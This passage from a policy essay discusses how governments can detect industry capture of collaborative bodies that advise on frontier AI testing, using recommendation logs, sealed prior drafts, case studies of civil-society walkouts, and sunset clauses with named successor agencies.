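A large loss from capture can therefore be weak capture, and a small one can be strong, as these invented figures show:

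| | Benefits (B) | Costs (K) | Loss from capture (C) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing scheme | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Reporting rule | 35 | 30 | 10 | −5 |

Companies have destroyed half the benefits of the testing scheme, but abolishing it would still leave the public worse off. The reporting rule has lost a much smaller share of its benefits, but its burdens now outweigh the benefits that remain.

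The right way to judge a collaborative body is to compare the decision the government made with the one it would have made without the body. A body that makes a good law slightly worse should close, even though the law is still worth keeping.

Abolishing a body can also give companies what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced, and they suspect that this is now more common than capture that keeps out competitors. In such cases, the remedy may be to replace the body with a stronger one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling. France replaced its drug regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

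But a replacement can have the same problem as the old body. Moss and Carpenter describe Carrigan's finding that voters and legislators, as well as oil companies, had pushed the Minerals Management Service towards favouring the industry, and that legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims. Before replacing an AI body, a government should check whether its own instructions caused the problem. A body told both to speed up AI adoption and to recommend when to stop a release may favour companies even if nobody lobbies it.

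### A record that starts before the work does

To find the four traces of a better decision, reviewers need to know what the government thought beforehand. Officials' memories are unreliable evidence of this, because those who like the body will remember learning from it and those who don't will remember having already planned everything.

Before the first meeting, officials should write down what they would decide today on each question and how likely they think they are to carry it out. Each member should file its position, its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. A public auditor can hold these papers and publish them when the body reports. Officials should also list their earlier meetings with companies, because industry can exert influence in several ways before a draft exists.

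Once work begins, the body's secretary keeps a log of every recommendation:

- who proposed it and who objected
- whether it was in the government's draft
- what the government answered
- what changed in the decision, and how much
- whether the change was in force a year later.

Research on the British Parliament shows why the log needs all of these. The Constitution Unit, a research centre, worked with House of Commons staff to study seven select committees, the groups of MPs that examine government departments. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, reports that the government accepted around 40 per cent of the committees' recommendations and that a similar proportion were implemented. Proposals for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant changes also succeeded.

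Caygill lists problems that researchers have found with using acceptance rates to measure influence. Governments accept weak recommendations more readily, so a committee could raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. Governments also sometimes accept a recommendation and then do nothing. The Constitution Unit's researchers found that committees affected departments partly by generating fear, and the log won't show when an official drops a bad idea because a committee would attack it. Reviewers need to interview officials as well as read the log.

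A government with many similar questions could go further and assign them at random. If it has to choose tests for 20 dangerous capabilities, it could draw 10 by lot for the body and give the other 10 to its own staff and an ordinary consultation. Experts could then grade all the tests without knowing who chose them. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the draw would prevent officials from steering the easy ones to the body.

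### A worked example

Suppose a body advises a government on testing frontier AI. In two years it makes 40 recommendations, and the government adopts 24. The sealed draft shows that officials had already planned 18 of those 24, so only six of the 40 recommendations, or 15 per cent, changed a decision. A minister could still truthfully say that the government had accepted 60 per cent of the advice.

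Six out of 40 may still be a good result. If one of the six extended testing to models that companies use only internally, it could matter more than the other 39 recommendations combined. The body may also have kept some of the 18 plans from being dropped. If officials had given each plan an 80 per cent chance of surviving, they would have expected to lose three or four.

Companies and civil society disagreed on 15 points in the same log, and companies won 12 of them. If each side had an even chance on each point, companies would win 12 or more only about 1.8 per cent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The result is a warning sign of capture, but there are possible innocent explanations. Companies may have been right, particularly on engineering. They may have contested only the points they expected to win, or the government may have agreed with them all along. The three points they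 lost may also have been the important ones.

Reviewers can test these explanations in order:

| Check | Invented result | Points still in question |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the 12 points with the sealed draft | The draft already had the companies' wording on 8 | 4 |
| Ask independent experts to compare the old and new wording without knowing who wanted which | They prefer the new wording on 3, because the original tests would not have worked | 1 |
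| Trace the last change through drafts, minutes and letters | A company asked for it and threatened to withhold its next model; nobody else wanted it | 1, with evidence of intent and cause |

The last change made repeat testing optional. It meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements, but their definition of capture also requires policy to shift repeatedly, so one clause doesn't prove that companies captured the body. The change does justify reopening the clause and asking why officials gave in to the threat. If smaller developers and university laboratories had also asked for the change because of the cost of repeat testing, the evidence against the company would be much weaker. The change to discrimination risks in the EU code left a similar doubt.

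These checks could also miss company influence. The eight points in the draft may have come from earlier lobbying, so reviewers need the list of earlier meetings. The 15 disputes include only questions that the body discussed. If three members asked to discuss compulsory audits and the chair refused each time, the companies would have won a dispute that the count leaves out. The log should therefore include topics that members proposed and the body declined to discuss.

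### Forty initiatives and little evidence of results

Most voluntary bodies have kept no such record. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies work with civil society, and sometimes governments, to set standards that affect human rights. The initiatives include Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council, and more than 10,000 companies take part across all 40.

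MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began at Harvard Law School, concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect people from abuse by companies, though they could be useful for learning and building trust. It based this conclusion on a decade of work, including hundreds of interviews and a review of more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules.

| What MSI Integrity looked for | What it found |
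|---|---|
| Both industry and civil society on the main board | 98 per cent of initiatives that disclosed their board's make-up |
| People affected by the companies on the board | 13 per cent, and never a majority |
| A public list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 initiatives with power to discipline members |
| Published outcomes of complaints | 7 of the 27 with a complaints procedure |
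| Direct measurement of effects on the people they were meant to protect, in the previous five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |

Almost every board had civil society members, so their presence alone doesn't guarantee good monitoring. MSI Integrity found that these members often lacked the money and time to push for reforms, which usually also needed companies' support. Many initiatives reported how many factories they had audited or how many countries they covered, as if growth were evidence of success. In one failure listed in MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ*, Social Accountability International certified a garment factory in Pakistan as safe three weeks before a fire killed nearly 300 workers.

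The review has considerable limits. MSI Integrity relied largely on what the initiatives published, did not fully assess each one, and couldn't measure effects on the ground for all 40. A lack of evidence that the initiatives succeeded also doesn't show that they failed, and the review didn't compare what companies did with what they would have done otherwise. By the time it published the review, MSI Integrity had decided to promote an alternative, businesses run by workers and communities.

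Bennett Freeman, who helped create or govern four of these initiatives, replied in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Time to Bury MSIs?* that it was too early to write them off. He argued that they differ too much for broad generalisations and that their founders meant them to supplement governments, but he conceded that their direct effect was difficult to show. Both sides therefore agree on the most important point for a new AI body, which is that after two decades or more, nobody could say with much confidence what many of these initiatives had changed.

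These results apply only partly to collaboration on AI safety, because only one of the 40 initiatives was specific to technology and most oversaw companies instead of advising a government. Still, MSI Integrity's advice to governments applies directly to AI. It recommends that they treat a voluntary initiative as a sign of a gap in the law and fill that gap with regulation.

### When a member walks out

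Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the Partnership in 2016. When Access Now left, the Partnership had over 100 members, more than half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups.

Access Now had been a member for about a year. In Access Now's *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it had said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". Its resignation letter gave these reasons for leaving:

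- Civil society had an increasingly small role.
- The Partnership had not changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered that changing an industry takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that she cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest, and work on fairness and transparency that had influenced companies, though she declined to name the companies involved in that work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful.

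The disagreement over a ban is weak evidence against the Partnership, since Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition and were never likely to support banning it. The complaint about companies' behaviour is more serious, but outsiders can't settle it, because the Partnership published no list of what each company did before and after joining. A civil society group can protect itself by writing down, on the day it joins an AI body, which changes it expects and by when.

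A joint walkout has more force than a single resignation. In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. Sixteen months later, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout left together. Nine of them explained in EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015) that industry members couldn't agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's consent. The advocates had proposed, as a minimum, that companies should not identify strangers by name as they walk down a public street.

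Alvaro Bedoya, one of the nine, said most leading companies already asked customers before turning facial recognition on, while their trade associations argued for less protection, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He added that without consumer groups the talks would be an "industry" process and no longer a multi-stakeholder one.

Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015) reports that NTIA was "disappointed" by the boycott but carried on, and that technology groups promised to finish the code alone. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* records that "a group of stakeholders" agreed on a text in June 2016. The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the text only "encouraged"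 companies to "consider" the risks and did not ask them to obtain consent. The one benefit the federation saw was that such a weak text strengthened the case for a law.

The walkout stopped industry from presenting the code as something privacy groups had accepted. It did not stop the code, and it removed the people most likely to object to each clause, as the health groups' departure from England's Responsibility Deal had done. The loss was probably small in this case, because the privacy groups had won so little in 16 months of objecting.

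Some groups refuse to take part. In November 2025, Canadian organisations and researchers rejected their government's 30-day consultation on AI strategy and planned to hold their own (Citizen Lab, 2025). ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (January 2026) announced the alternative consultation and criticised the official task force as heavily skewed towards industry. The official process had continued without them and drew more than 11,300 participants, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

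A group loses most by leaving when the body gives it real rights, such as access to test results and a written answer to its dissents. A group with those rights can refuse to endorse a text and still remain a member. If members can only attend meetings, a group loses little by leaving, and threatening to leave works best before the body publishes a text for which it needs the group's endorsement. The group should first state what would make it stay and set a deadline, because a government can't respond to a demand it learns about only from a resignation letter.

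### Warning signs and an outside review

None of the following signs proves capture, but two or three together would justify an early review.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything the government adopts was already its plan | The plans were good and survived criticism | Look for plans that the body improved or stopped |
| The text gets vaguer with each draft | The science is uncertain | Ask two engineers to apply the rule separately to the same model and see whether they agree |
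| Critics resign or send junior staff | They are short of money | Have someone outside the body interview them |
| Companies deliver evidence late or in part | They are fixing a security problem | Compare each delivery with what the company promised |
| Annual reports count members and meetings | Results take time | Ask for one decision that changed, and the evidence for it |
| Ministers keep citing the body's unfinished work as a reason to delay a law | New evidence has raised a real doubt | Ask which result would end the delay |

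The body shouldn't choose its own reviewer. Moss and Carpenter describe an argument by Livermore and Revesz that the White House office that reviews federal regulations is hard to capture because it covers every subject. An industry that wants to influence the office has to compete with all the others. By the same reasoning, a national audit office would be a better reviewer than another AI organisation. Livermore and Revesz also favour re-examining old rules, because a company that has captured a rule then has to keep spending to defend it.

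An audit office would need to borrow people who understand AI tests, and some will have ties to companies. It can limit this problem by having them answer technical questions while its own staff write the conclusions. Reviewers should have access to the confidential evidence and speak to members who left. One reviewer should be assigned to argue for closing the body, because most interviewees will owe their seats or salaries to it. Moss and Carpenter mention Kwak's similar suggestion that agencies employ independent "devil's advocates".

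### An end date and a successor

A body with no end date continues unless someone acts to close it. Under US law, most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. But an agency can renew a committee by explaining why it still needs the committee, without showing that the committee's advice improved any decision.

A frontier AI body could be set up for two years, with an outside review starting after 15 months. It would close automatically at the end of the two years unless the government published evidence for renewing it. That evidence should at least show that the body changed some decisions, that independent experts judged more of those changes to be improvements than mistakes, and that the government's own staff couldn't have done the same work as well. A body that narrowly fails because of mild capture might get six months to make specific repairs.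 A body that has changed no decisions in two years should close, even if all its members liked taking part.

Fixed end dates have drawbacks. Companies that dislike a body can stall until it expires, and a minister can quietly let it lapse after an unwelcome report. To discourage stalling, the law could make testing compulsory from the day a voluntary body closes. To prevent a minister from quietly letting a body lapse, the law should require the minister to publish the outside review and respond to it at least two months before the end date. The government also needs a short extension for emergencies, perhaps 90 days and usable only once, in case the date falls during a serious incident.

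Closing the body must not end the government's access to models. Before the body starts work, its founding agreement should name the agency that will take over, and that agency should have ready:

- at least a few engineers who have run the body's tests themselves
- copies of the test software, the reports and the log
- access agreements with companies that transfer to the agency automatically
- a list of dangerous faults that companies haven't yet fixed, with a deadline for each
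- a draft of the compulsory rule, and money to enforce it for the first year.

The agency can find out whether it is ready by running one complete round of tests each year without the body's help. If its engineers can't finish the round, the government should hire more while the body can still train them.
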